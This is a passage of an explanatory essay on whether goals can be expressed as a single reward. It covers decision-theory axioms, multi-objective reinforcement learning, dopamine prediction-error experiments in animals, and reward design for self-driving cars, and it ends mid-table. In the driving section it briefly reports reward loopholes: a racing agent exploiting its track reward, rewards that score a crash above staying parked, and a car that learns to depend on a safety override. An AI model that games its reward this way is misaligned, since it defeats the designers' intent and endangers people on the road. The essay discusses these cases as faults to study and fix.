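Skalse and Abate's second class of tasks involves risk. Many people would prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. We can model them as maximising the expected square root of their total reward, which is 2.24 for the guaranteed 5 and 1.66 for the gamble. But if they already have 100, taking the guaranteed 5 gives √105, or 10.25, while the gamble averages 10.27, so they should gamble. The right choice depends on what they have already earned, and a Markov reward can't take that into account. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount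 factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank every trajectory alike have returns that differ only in scale and by an added constant, so one return can't be the square root of the other.

These people still satisfy the first four axioms, because they maximise the expected value of a number. Another kind of caution violates the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both, and no utility function fits both choices. This is the Allais paradox, which *Three Dogmas* cites against the independence axiom.

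The third class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which does not require the agent ever to return. In a known environment, a designer can list every state from which return is possible and penalise the others. But that list will be wrong in a different environment, and Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in all environments. Modal tasks are useful when engineers train a robot in a simulator, which may underestimate how easily the robot can get stuck.

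### Strict priorities and incomparable values

Some people want safety to come before everything else. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, turn this into an axiom, under which a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe one. In their example, an agent gives up a large reward when the other path is safer, but takes the larger reward when both paths are equally safe. Representing its preferences takes two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, with the second used only to break ties in the first. This violates the continuity axiom, because no risk of disaster is small enough for a larger reward to offset it. Hausner showed in 1954 that, if the other three axioms hold, a list of numbers compared in this way can always represent the preferences.

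Engineers can often get the same behaviour with a large penalty. Suppose routes that aren't equally safe differ in crash risk by at least one in a million, and no saving in time is worth more than 100 points. A crash penalty above 100 million points then ranks the routes as strict priority would. This method stops working if the differences in risk can be smaller, as they can when the taxi chooses between routes at random.

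Few people would want strict priority for safety if they saw it in action. The taxi would drive an extra hour to reduce the risk of a crash by one in a billion, and it would be safest not driving at all. I suspect that when people say "safety first" they usually mean a very large penalty for accidents, which one number can express, or a limit on risk.

Limits cause a different problem, because they can make preferences violate independence. Suppose the owner wants the taxi to earn as much as possible without losing battery charge on average. Plan A earns 5 a day and leaves the charge unchanged, while plan B earns 10 and loses 2 units, so the owner prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now the owner tosses a coin each morning. On heads the taxi follows the plan, and on tails it stays at a charger, where it earns nothing and gains 4 units. Plan A now averages earnings of 2.5 and a gain of 2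 units, and plan B averages 5 and a gain of 1. Both plans satisfy the limit, so the owner prefers B. Adding the same coin toss to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity.

Completeness fails in a more familiar way. *Three Dogmas* quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. It also suggests that a walk on the beach and breakfast may have no common measure. Lacking a common measure is different from being tied. Someone who finds two jobs exactly equally good should take whichever one then adds £100 to its salary, but the same raise wouldn't help many people choose between a career in medicine and one in music. A single number can't represent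 their indecision, as with justice and mercy.

### Changing the state or questioning the goal

Many of these failures disappear if the agent remembers more. If the state of the robot with the buttons includes the last colour it pressed, the designer can reward it for pressing the other one. The music player can keep a list of tracks, and the cautious gambler can keep a running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops this method by adding a "stock" to the state that tracks past rewards. Abel and Ho note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that this method allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

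Memory also helps the user who wanted the compromise. If the state includes both totals, the agent can receive the smaller one as its reward when the run ends. The specialists and the coin toss then earn 0 and the compromise earns 4, so maximizing this single reward selects the policy that no weighting could. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because their theorem assumes fixed states and concerns average scores.

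A drawback of basing rewards on whole histories is that the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two possible actions at each step, there are over a billion action sequences after thirty steps. Abel and colleagues doubted in 2021 that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A short summary of the past is usually enough, but someone has to know what to include in it.

Designers can also describe the goal in another formal language. A reward machine, for example, tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached, and temporal logic specifies what must happen and when. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a ranking of policies that reward machines and temporal logic can express but a Markov reward can't, and another that a Markov reward can express but temporal logic can't.

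Violating the fifth axiom doesn't seem to me to weaken the reward hypothesis much. Wanting variety in music is not irrational, and Sutton's wording requires only that the agent receive a number. A designer could track the agent's history and send the right number at each step.

Adding memory doesn't make it possible to express a goal as a reward if the goal breaks one of the first four axioms. The user who wants balanced averages prefers a coin toss between the two specialists to either one. But the expected reward for the toss is the average of the two specialists' expected rewards, so it can't be higher than both. A defender of the hypothesis then has to argue that the goal is incoherent.

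That argument is strongest for transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original item and less money. The argument is weaker for independence. A parent with one ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child outright, because the toss is fair. A defender of the axiom can restore it by counting "won the ticket in a fair toss" as a separate outcome. But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever a preference violates the axiom, the axiom doesn't rule out any preferences. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices, so an agent can value randomising its actions without violating the axioms.

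The argument is weakest for the completeness axiom, which the economist Robert Aumann criticised in 1962 for requiring a judgement on every pair of options. A person who can't rank medicine and music isn't making an obvious mistake. Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence that people choose irrationally by distinguishing between expressing a goal and pursuing it. This is fair when someone pursues a clear goal badly, but it doesn't provide a ranking for someone who has none. If we call every goal that lacks a complete ranking incoherent, the reward hypothesis becomes true by definition, and we learn little from it about the goals people have.

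### Rewards with several numbers

Researchers in multi-objective RL instead give the agent a vector reward, with one number for each objective. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some vector reward, including the set that Alice could not express with a single number. A vector also lets the designer apply a rule other than a weighted sum. Chebyshev weighting, for example, chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, it chooses the compromise, which falls short by 6 on each objective, over the specialists, which each fall short by 10 on one.

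Such rules work less well in practice. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared linear and Chebyshev weighting with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once. One test was a game in which a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasure takes longer to reach. They trained the weighted methods separately with each of eleven pairs of weights and averaged the results of ten trials. All the methods finished with similar scores for overall coverage of the trade-offs, but Pareto Q-learning learned much faster. Across their experiments, the weighted methods often lost good solutions they had already found. However, Pareto Q-learning stores values for every state and action, so it needs too much memory for large environments. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed version of Chebyshev weighting worked better than weighted sums on Pareto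 fronts that curve inwards, but still had difficulty when the front also had gaps.

Non-linear rules are also harder to learn from, because the agent has only noisy estimates of its average scores. Suppose the rule takes the smaller of two averages, and both true averages are 5, but the estimates come out as (4, 6) half the time and (6, 4) the other half. Each estimate is right on average, but the rule always gives 4 instead of 5. Such bias affects the calculations that improve the policy, and correcting for it has required many more samples than ordinary RL. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that avoids this increase for one broad class of rules, so that halving the error takes about four times as many samples, as in ordinary RL.

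Despite their limits, weighted sums are by far the most common choice for problems with several objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). One reason, according to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that any standard RL algorithm can use the rewards once the designer has combined them.

People who judge an agent's behaviour could also report conflicts between objectives directly. In training from human judgements, a person usually chooses the better of two attempts, and developers often discard the pair if the person can't choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add "incomparable" as an answer distinct from "equally good". A person could give this answer when one driving style is faster and the other is safer. The system can use such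 answers to identify where the objectives conflict, and can learn a vector reward from many of them.

Drago and colleagues also show the drawbacks of this approach. The designer has to specify how many objectives there are. They prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, which would guarantee that training can't get stuck in a second-best solution. There is also no longer a single best policy. The system can offer a choice between faster and safer driving, but somebody still has to choose one before the car sets off. The same is true of a chatbot whose users want different things.

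## Dopamine and the brain's learning signals

An animal has the same difficulty as the designer of the taxi. It may be hungry, thirsty and wary of predators at once, but it can only move in one direction. Neuroscientists have spent decades looking for the signals from which its brain learns where to go, and the one they have studied most is dopamine, a chemical that a small group of midbrain neurons releases across large parts of the brain. If brains learned everything from one such signal, that would strongly support the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is meant to explain the intelligence of animals and people.

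### A signal of surprise

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) used an idea from RL to explain recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice would have come.

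Schultz and his co-authors proposed that the neurons signal a prediction error, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected:

error = reward + γ × next value − current value

A value here is a predicted return, as in the noughts-and-crosses program. Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the light comes on one step before the juice. The monkey can't tell when the next light will come, so we can treat the value of waiting as 0.

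| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

The error also drives learning. If each error changes the light's value by a tenth of the error, the first drop of juice raises that value from 0 to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. As the value approaches 1, the error when the juice arrives shrinks toward zero and learning stops.

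Dopamine neurons signal surprise about whether things are going better or worse than expected. The recordings don't fit dopamine's popular description as the brain's pleasure chemical. The trained monkey still worked for the juice and drank it, and there is no reason to think it enjoyed the juice any less, but the neurons no longer responded. A puff of air on the hand, which is surprising but unpleasant, did not produce the same burst.

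The formula also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so the error that would drive learning is 0.

The neurons in these experiments behaved much alike. Between 55% and 80% of them showed each response, and they fired the same way for a piece of apple as for juice. They seem to send a single number to many brain regions at once. But Schultz and colleagues suspected that a single number would be enough only when an animal has few choices. An animal that knew things had gone well, but not which reward had arrived, might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

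### Many predictions of one reward

The error formula uses an average return, so a guaranteed 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing have the same value, even though the second is riskier. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, asked whether dopamine neurons preserve this difference. They took the idea from distributional RL, a machine-learning method in which many predictors learn from the same rewards but differ in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises.

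Suppose a cue leads to 10 drops of juice half the time and to nothing otherwise. A predictor that weights positive and negative prediction errors equally settles at 5. An optimistic predictor, which weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones, settles at 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) on rewarded trials balances 7.5 on unrewarded ones. A pessimistic predictor with the opposite weights settles at 2.5. If the cue always led to 5 drops, all three would settle at 5, so the spread between their predictions reflects how uncertain the reward is. After the uncertain cue, a reward of 5 drops would produce a negative error in the optimistic predictor and a positive error in the pessimistic one.

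Dabney and colleagues found this pattern in recordings from mice that received one of seven volumes of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the volume was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired above their usual rate and 10 fired below it. Differences between animals can't explain the result, because both kinds of neuron appeared in the mouse with the most recorded cells (6 and 5 of its 16 cells). In a second task, cues signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Ten of 31 neurons were significantly optimistic about the 50% cue and nine were significantly pessimistic, while chance alone would produce about three such neurons in total. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports similar diversity in single neurons from the cortex of primates.

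Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount the future. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (2020) describes one dopamine neuron in monkeys whose firing best fitted a discount factor of 0.66 and another that best fitted 0, which means that only the immediate reward counted. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found that the time horizon in rats became shorter from the lower part of the striatum to its upper, outer part. The striatum is a large region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine. Masset and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. The neurons' discount factors in one task correlated with those in the other, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell rather than the task.

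A brain that uses several discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step has the same value as an immediate reward of 0.81. With a factor of 0.5, the delayed reward is worth 0.25 and the immediate one is still worth 0.81, so two neurons with these factors can together tell the rewards apart. Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, combined this idea with Dabney's. They could reconstruct a map of the likely size and timing of a coming reward from 450 milliseconds of dopamine activity in mice at the start of a cue.

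A mixture of discount factors may also explain a familiar kind of impatience. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that a model built from many small agents, each with its own fixed discount factor, discounts hyperbolically, which means steeply over the near future and gently over the distant future. An animal that averages the factors 0.9 and 0.5 prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 1.2 one step later, which it values at 0.84. If both rewards are ten steps further away, it values them at about 0.175 and 0.189, and prefers to wait for the larger one. This breaks the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, because adding the same delay before both rewards reverses the preference.

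None of these findings shows that the brain receives several rewards. In Dabney's model, every predictor learns from the same drop of liquid, but their predictions differ. A system with one reward can make any number of predictions about it. The findings are therefore evidence against the idea that the brain stores a single average, but not against the reward hypothesis.

### Errors that carry no value

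Dopamine that seems unrelated to reward poses a more serious difficulty for a single signal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one port for low tones and another for high tones. They measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, using a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. In the lower part, dopamine behaved like the error that Schultz and colleagues described. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the one being measured, and a larger or smaller reward than usual made no significant difference.

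Greenstreet and colleagues think that the tail of the striatum receives an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If the brain predicts a 50% chance of going left after a low tone, and the mouse goes left, the error is 0.5. Once the prediction rises to 90%, the error is 0.1. As expected, the signal shrank as the mice learned, and it grew again when they made the same movement after white noise instead of a familiar tone. When the experimenters triggered dopamine release in the tail as the mice chose, the mice became more likely over the session to repeat that choice. The same stimulation did not make them move more or like a place more.

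This signal trains a mouse to repeat its past choices, which is closer to imitation than to RL, with the mouse's own behavior as the demonstration. It could not have taught the task alone. In a computer model, a learner with only this signal kept choosing at random because it had only random choices to repeat. A learner with only the reward signal succeeded, and a learner with both succeeded faster. Consistent with the model, mice that lost the dopamine supply to the tail learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, and the effect grew consistently only after mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. It seems that reward teaches the mouse what to do and the second signal turns it into a habit. Such habits can last, and Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding region in primates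 in which associations survived for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

Dopamine may also help animals learn how events are related before any reward is involved. In a procedure called sensory preconditioning, an animal first experiences neutral cue A followed by neutral cue B, and only later learns that B leads to a reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues during the first stage, when there was no reward to predict. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019), dopamine neurons later respond to A, although A was never paired with a reward. To produce that response, the brain has to combine "A leads to B", which is a small piece of a world model, with "B leads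 to reward". Costa and colleagues' evidence is correlational, however, so it doesn't show that dopamine caused the rats to learn the link between A and B.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, proposed a division in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021) that makes room for results like these. He thinks dopamine carries three kinds of signal:

- a prediction error for the animal's overall reward, which is the signal in the monkey experiments
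- prediction errors for narrower rewards that train particular circuits, such as one that controls a movement
- error signals for supervised learning, where the brain finds out afterwards what a circuit's output should have been

The third kind gives a circuit the correct output rather than a score. After a blow to the face, for example, a circuit that predicts when to flinch can learn that it should have predicted a flinch. Byrnes's scheme is a hypothesis about how the brain is organised, and action prediction errors fit it only loosely, because they train a circuit on what the animal did rather than what it should have done. But the scheme shows why dopamine activity in a brain region is not enough to establish that the region is learning from reward.

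### Looking back from the reward

Even the original signal has become controversial. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that when something important happens, such as a reward, animals learn mainly by looking back for what came before it, rather than by learning what follows a cue. In their model, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning.

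The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose a tone comes before every reward, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward. Looking forward from the tone, the probability of a reward is 10%. Looking back from the reward, the probability of a tone is 100%. An animal can get from the second number to the first with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after tone) = P(tone before reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

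There are ten tones for each reward, so this gives 100% × 1/10 = 10%.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the two theories made different predictions, and all eleven results favoured ANCCR. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, a part of the lower striatum where support for the prediction-error theory was strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response rose over repeated drops in every mouse, whereas the error formula predicts that it will start high and fall slightly, because the first drops should be the most surprising. In another test, mice learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar water, while the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Every mouse learned the task, but the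 researchers' simulation of the standard theory learned nothing.

Defenders of the error formula can reply that its predictions depend on what the animal treats as its current situation, which the experimenter has to guess. Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every possible guess, but complain that this freedom makes the theory impossible to refute at present. Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, responded by giving mice extra rewards between trials. Licking and the dopamine response to the original cue both fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when the rewards came after a different cue. Qian and colleagues report that ANCCR can't explain this difference, but that the error formula can, given a suitable description of the time between trials. For example,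 if rewards without warning raise the value of waiting from 0 to 0.5, the error at the original cue falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports evidence for the formula at the level of cells. Its experiments stimulated neurons in the striatum that drive the dopamine neurons, and the response matched γ × next value − current value. Long, steady stimulation corresponds to a constant value. If γ is 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for a constant value of 1, and −0.2 for a constant value of 2. Dopamine activity settled below its normal level during this stimulation, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. This is good evidence that the circuit can compute the error, though an animal with such a circuit could also learn in other ways.

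Two papers from 2026 add to the case against the standard theory. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone led to sugar water. The 19 mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, while the 19 that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half, and the first group's extra trials did not make it learn sooner. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the 600-second group, 3.6 instead of 36.

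In standard models, more trials in the same time produce more learning. A defender of these models could make the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, since the error formula doesn't specify the rate, but that assumption would be added only to fit the result. In ANCCR, this proportionality follows from how rewards trigger learning.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested when mice forget that a cue predicts a reward. Mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard only A, with no reward, until they stopped responding to it. When A was rewarded again, these mice responded to it within a few trials, so the memory had survived. A second group heard A without a reward, mixed with trials in which B still led to one. These mice relearned A as slowly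 as they had learned it the first time, and 40% never did. This makes sense if animals learn by looking back from each reward to what came before it, because only the second group received rewards that did not follow A. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine at those rewards, the memory of A survived.

The hardest result for prediction-error theories to explain came from a third group, which heard A alone for five days and only then received the rewarded B trials. These theories can explain a surviving memory by supposing that the animal infers that the situation has changed and sets the old association aside. By the sixth day the third group should have set it aside, like the first group, but the later rewards still erased the association.

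The two 2026 papers and the original tests all come from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, so independent replications would be valuable. Even if ANCCR is right and dopamine is not the error in the table above, rewards still determine when the animal learns. Under ANCCR, the animal learns a map of causes and works out its predictions from that map.

### Hunger, thirst and the origin of rewards

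So far the drop of juice has had a fixed value of 1, but it is worth little to an animal that has just drunk its fill. We can model this by giving the body a target level for food and defining the reward for a meal as the reduction in squared distance from that target. A meal of 4 units is then worth 10² − 6² = 64 to an animal 10 units short of the target, and 4² − 0² = 16 to one 4 units short. If the animal is only 1 unit short, the meal overshoots the target by 3 units, so its value is 1² − 3² = −8.

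A single number can still express this goal, provided the animal's state includes how hungry it is. Learning is harder, because if a rat has stored only a total value for each place, learned while hungry, those values will mislead it when it is thirsty. *Reward Bases* (2024) proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by current need. Suppose the left arm of a maze has a value of 10 for food and 0 for water, and the right arm has 0 for food and 8 for water. With weights of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for water, left is worth 9 and right 0.8. If the rat becomes thirsty and the weights swap, left is worth 1 and right 7.2, so it turns right without relearning anything.

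Vamplew and his co-authors wanted this flexibility for the kitchen robot, and it would deal with the worry about thirsty animals approaching food. There is preliminary evidence for it in the brain, where some dopamine neurons carry errors about one type of reward more than the other. *Reward Bases* also cites an experiment in which separate groups of dopamine neurons became more active after food or water went directly into the stomach.

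Evolution has only one criterion, reproductive success, but an animal can't use that single number to learn by trial and error. By the time it has grandchildren, most of its decisions are far in the past, and if it dies young it can't try again. Natural selection produced animals with many innate rewards that arrive quickly, such as sweetness, warmth and relief from pain. The squirrel's reward of being less hungry is one of them.

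Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated this arrangement in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They chose a measure of fitness for simulated creatures, then ran an automatic search through possible reward functions, scoring each by how fit the creatures became when they spent their lives learning from it. The best reward function did not need to resemble the fitness measure, and could do better than rewarding fitness directly. For example, if a creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, a reward for drinking may help it eat more over its lifetime, even when the fitness measure counts only food.

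An innate reward can also occur without the benefit that made it useful. A diet drink tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. People who enjoy it are pursuing their reward without error, even though the sweetness no longer brings the energy it once did.

In Sutton and Barto's terms, the brain circuits that compute hunger are part of the environment. This lets us describe an animal as an RL agent, but it puts much inherited knowledge outside the agent. The designer of an artificial agent has to supply the equivalent of that knowledge without millions of generations to test it.

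### Whether the brain reduces to reward

If "reducible to reward" means that a brain learns only from reward prediction errors, the experiments in mice and rats are strong evidence against it. Greenstreet and colleagues found a teaching signal that does not depend on reward, and tested it by intervening as well as by recording. Costa's rats learned how neutral cues were related before any reward was involved.

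Silver and colleagues could accept this and say that the other kinds of learning exist because they help the animal get reward. Habits free it to attend to other things, and learning that two neutral cues are linked may help it get reward later. The habit system in mice fits this reply well, since it consolidates choices the animal has already learned from reward. But the reply is about what learning is for, and they could make it just as well if dopamine had no connection with reward. Free-energy theory reduces reward to prediction about as easily, by treating an animal's needs as predictions that it acts to fulfil.

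The evidence therefore suggests that the brain combines reward learning with other kinds of learning, and that much of what it finds rewarding is inherited. This evidence comes almost entirely from mice, rats and monkeys working for drops of liquid in trials lasting a few seconds, and nobody has done a comparable experiment on a child learning grammar.

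## Self-driving cars: many objectives in one score

A self-driving car has to reach its destination without hurting anyone. It should also obey the law, give its passengers a comfortable ride and be courteous to other road users, for example by letting them merge. These objectives conflict, and how much each one matters depends on the situation. Sharp braking is bad driving on an empty road, but the car should brake sharply if a child runs out. Waiting for a large gap is considerate at a quiet junction, but it holds up the drivers behind at a busy one.

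Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, add fuel, wear on the vehicle and pollution to the list. They note that the right balance also varies by region and by passenger. Someone going to a chemist for urgent medicine loses far more by being dropped off halfway than someone going for a snack, and the car is unlikely to have information about the reason for the trip.

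A single number may still be able to express the goal. The reward can depend on the situation, for example by penalising sharp braking only when the road is clear. But the designer then has to write rules for many situations instead of choosing one weight per objective, and a weighted sum can miss a good compromise whatever the weights. Driving mainly tests whether people can specify the reward and whether a car can learn from it.

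### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving and studied ten of them closely, writing to their authors for missing details. They devised eight checks for common faults in a reward.

| Check | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 clearly did, for example by penalising lane changes |
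| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | 9 of 9 did |
| Can the car exploit a loophole? | A racing car kept to the middle of the track when a better line was available |
| Is an outcome missing? | Without a term for comfort, the car may jerk its passengers about |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both cover damage to the car |
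| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 groups that described their process had |
| Is the published description complete? | 1 of 10 was |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and the crashing car scored higher under seven of those nine. One of the ten, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point for every metre of progress and, by their account, subtracts only 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore scores about 500, compared with 0 for a parked car.

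The third check measures how far apart crashes must be before driving scores higher than staying parked. Suppose the reward is +1 per kilometre and −10 per crash. A car that averages D kilometres between crashes earns an average of D − 10 from one crash to the next, while a parked car earns 0, so driving scores higher if crashes average more than 10 kilometres apart. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and up to one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. To put the break-even point at the San Francisco rate, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to 24,800.

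Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the others were for ordinary driving.

A car trained with the −10 penalty would not necessarily crash every 11 kilometres, because each crash still lowers its score by 10. The fault matters when driving more safely means covering less distance. If driving faster adds 11 kilometres to the day's total for each additional crash, the car scores higher by driving faster.

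Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. With a high penalty, an untrained car that crashes constantly may learn that standing still scores best, and never learn to drive. To avoid this without settling for a low penalty, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper level as the car improves.

Tuning by trial and error hides such faults. The designer adjusts the weights until the trained car drives acceptably, so the result depends on the algorithm and training time. With a better algorithm or longer training, the same weights may produce driving that nobody has examined.

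Even an objective as simple as progress is hard to write down. If the reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead of inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60, but somebody would still have to put a price on a passenger's fright when the car brakes late.

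Newer systems often include more objectives. The reward in *FocusDrive* (2026) covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. But *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a planner for a simulated driving challenge, acknowledges that the planner's score omits comfort and that its training labels omit traffic lights, so the planner can run a red light. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward except Knox and colleagues' list, which people have to apply by hand.

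### Learning on a real road

Even with a perfect reward, a car might not learn to drive. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine practical difficulties, and five of them are easy to see in driving if we count hidden facts and changing conditions separately.

AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go and could lose millions of games harmlessly, but a car that learns on the road can cause harm when it makes a mistake. The most important mistakes are also too rare for the car to learn much from them. If a hundred cars each drive 500 kilometres a day and crash at the national human rate, the fleet has one crash every 16 days.

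Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a robot vehicle whose brakes responded late. At 30 metres a second, a car covers 15 metres during a half-second delay, and a learner that observes only the present moment may attribute the slowdown to the wrong action. The designers solved this by including the vehicle's recent history in the learner's observations.

A self-driving car can only partially observe its surroundings. Its sensors can't detect a child behind a parked van, or whether the driver at the next junction has noticed the car. Memory helps if the child was visible a second ago, but not if the child was behind the van all along.

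Driving conditions change as brakes wear, roads freeze and councils move lanes. These changes are related to partial observation, because a car that can't measure brake wear can only detect that the same pedal pressure now takes longer to stop it.

*Safety limits.* A designer can set a limit on the rate of near misses, for example, but records of ordinary driving contain few violations to learn from. Designers may also add a separate controller that overrides dangerous actions, but a car trained without these limits could learn to rely on the override, approaching every red light too fast because the controller always brakes in time.

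*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested two leading algorithms on four simulated bodies, from a pole balanced on a cart to a walking humanoid. Late observations and late actions did more harm than late rewards, which generally had to arrive about 100 steps late before performance dropped much. When the researchers combined several difficulties, even mild ones, both algorithms failed quickly. Neither algorithm is current, and the experiments involved no cars, but the results show that a learner may fail when it faces a combination of difficulties it can handle separately.

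### Adding reward to imitation

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by first training the car to imitate people. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), a study mainly from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, tested how much RL then adds. It used over 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. To find the hardest segments, the researchers used a separate model to estimate how likely an earlier planner was to crash or nearly crash in each one.

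Their method maximises the sum of two quantities:

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the experts' actions

The second part is imitation, and λ sets its weight. The reward covers only safety. It falls below 0 when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. For example, passing 0.4 metres from a van lowers the reward by 0.6, and being 0.7 metres inside the edge at the same time lowers it by another 0.3. Lu and colleagues left progress, comfort and traffic law out of the reward because the car could learn them from the experts.

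The table compares four methods, all trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure means the car collided or left the road. Progress is the distance the car covered as a share of the expert's distance.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Progress, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
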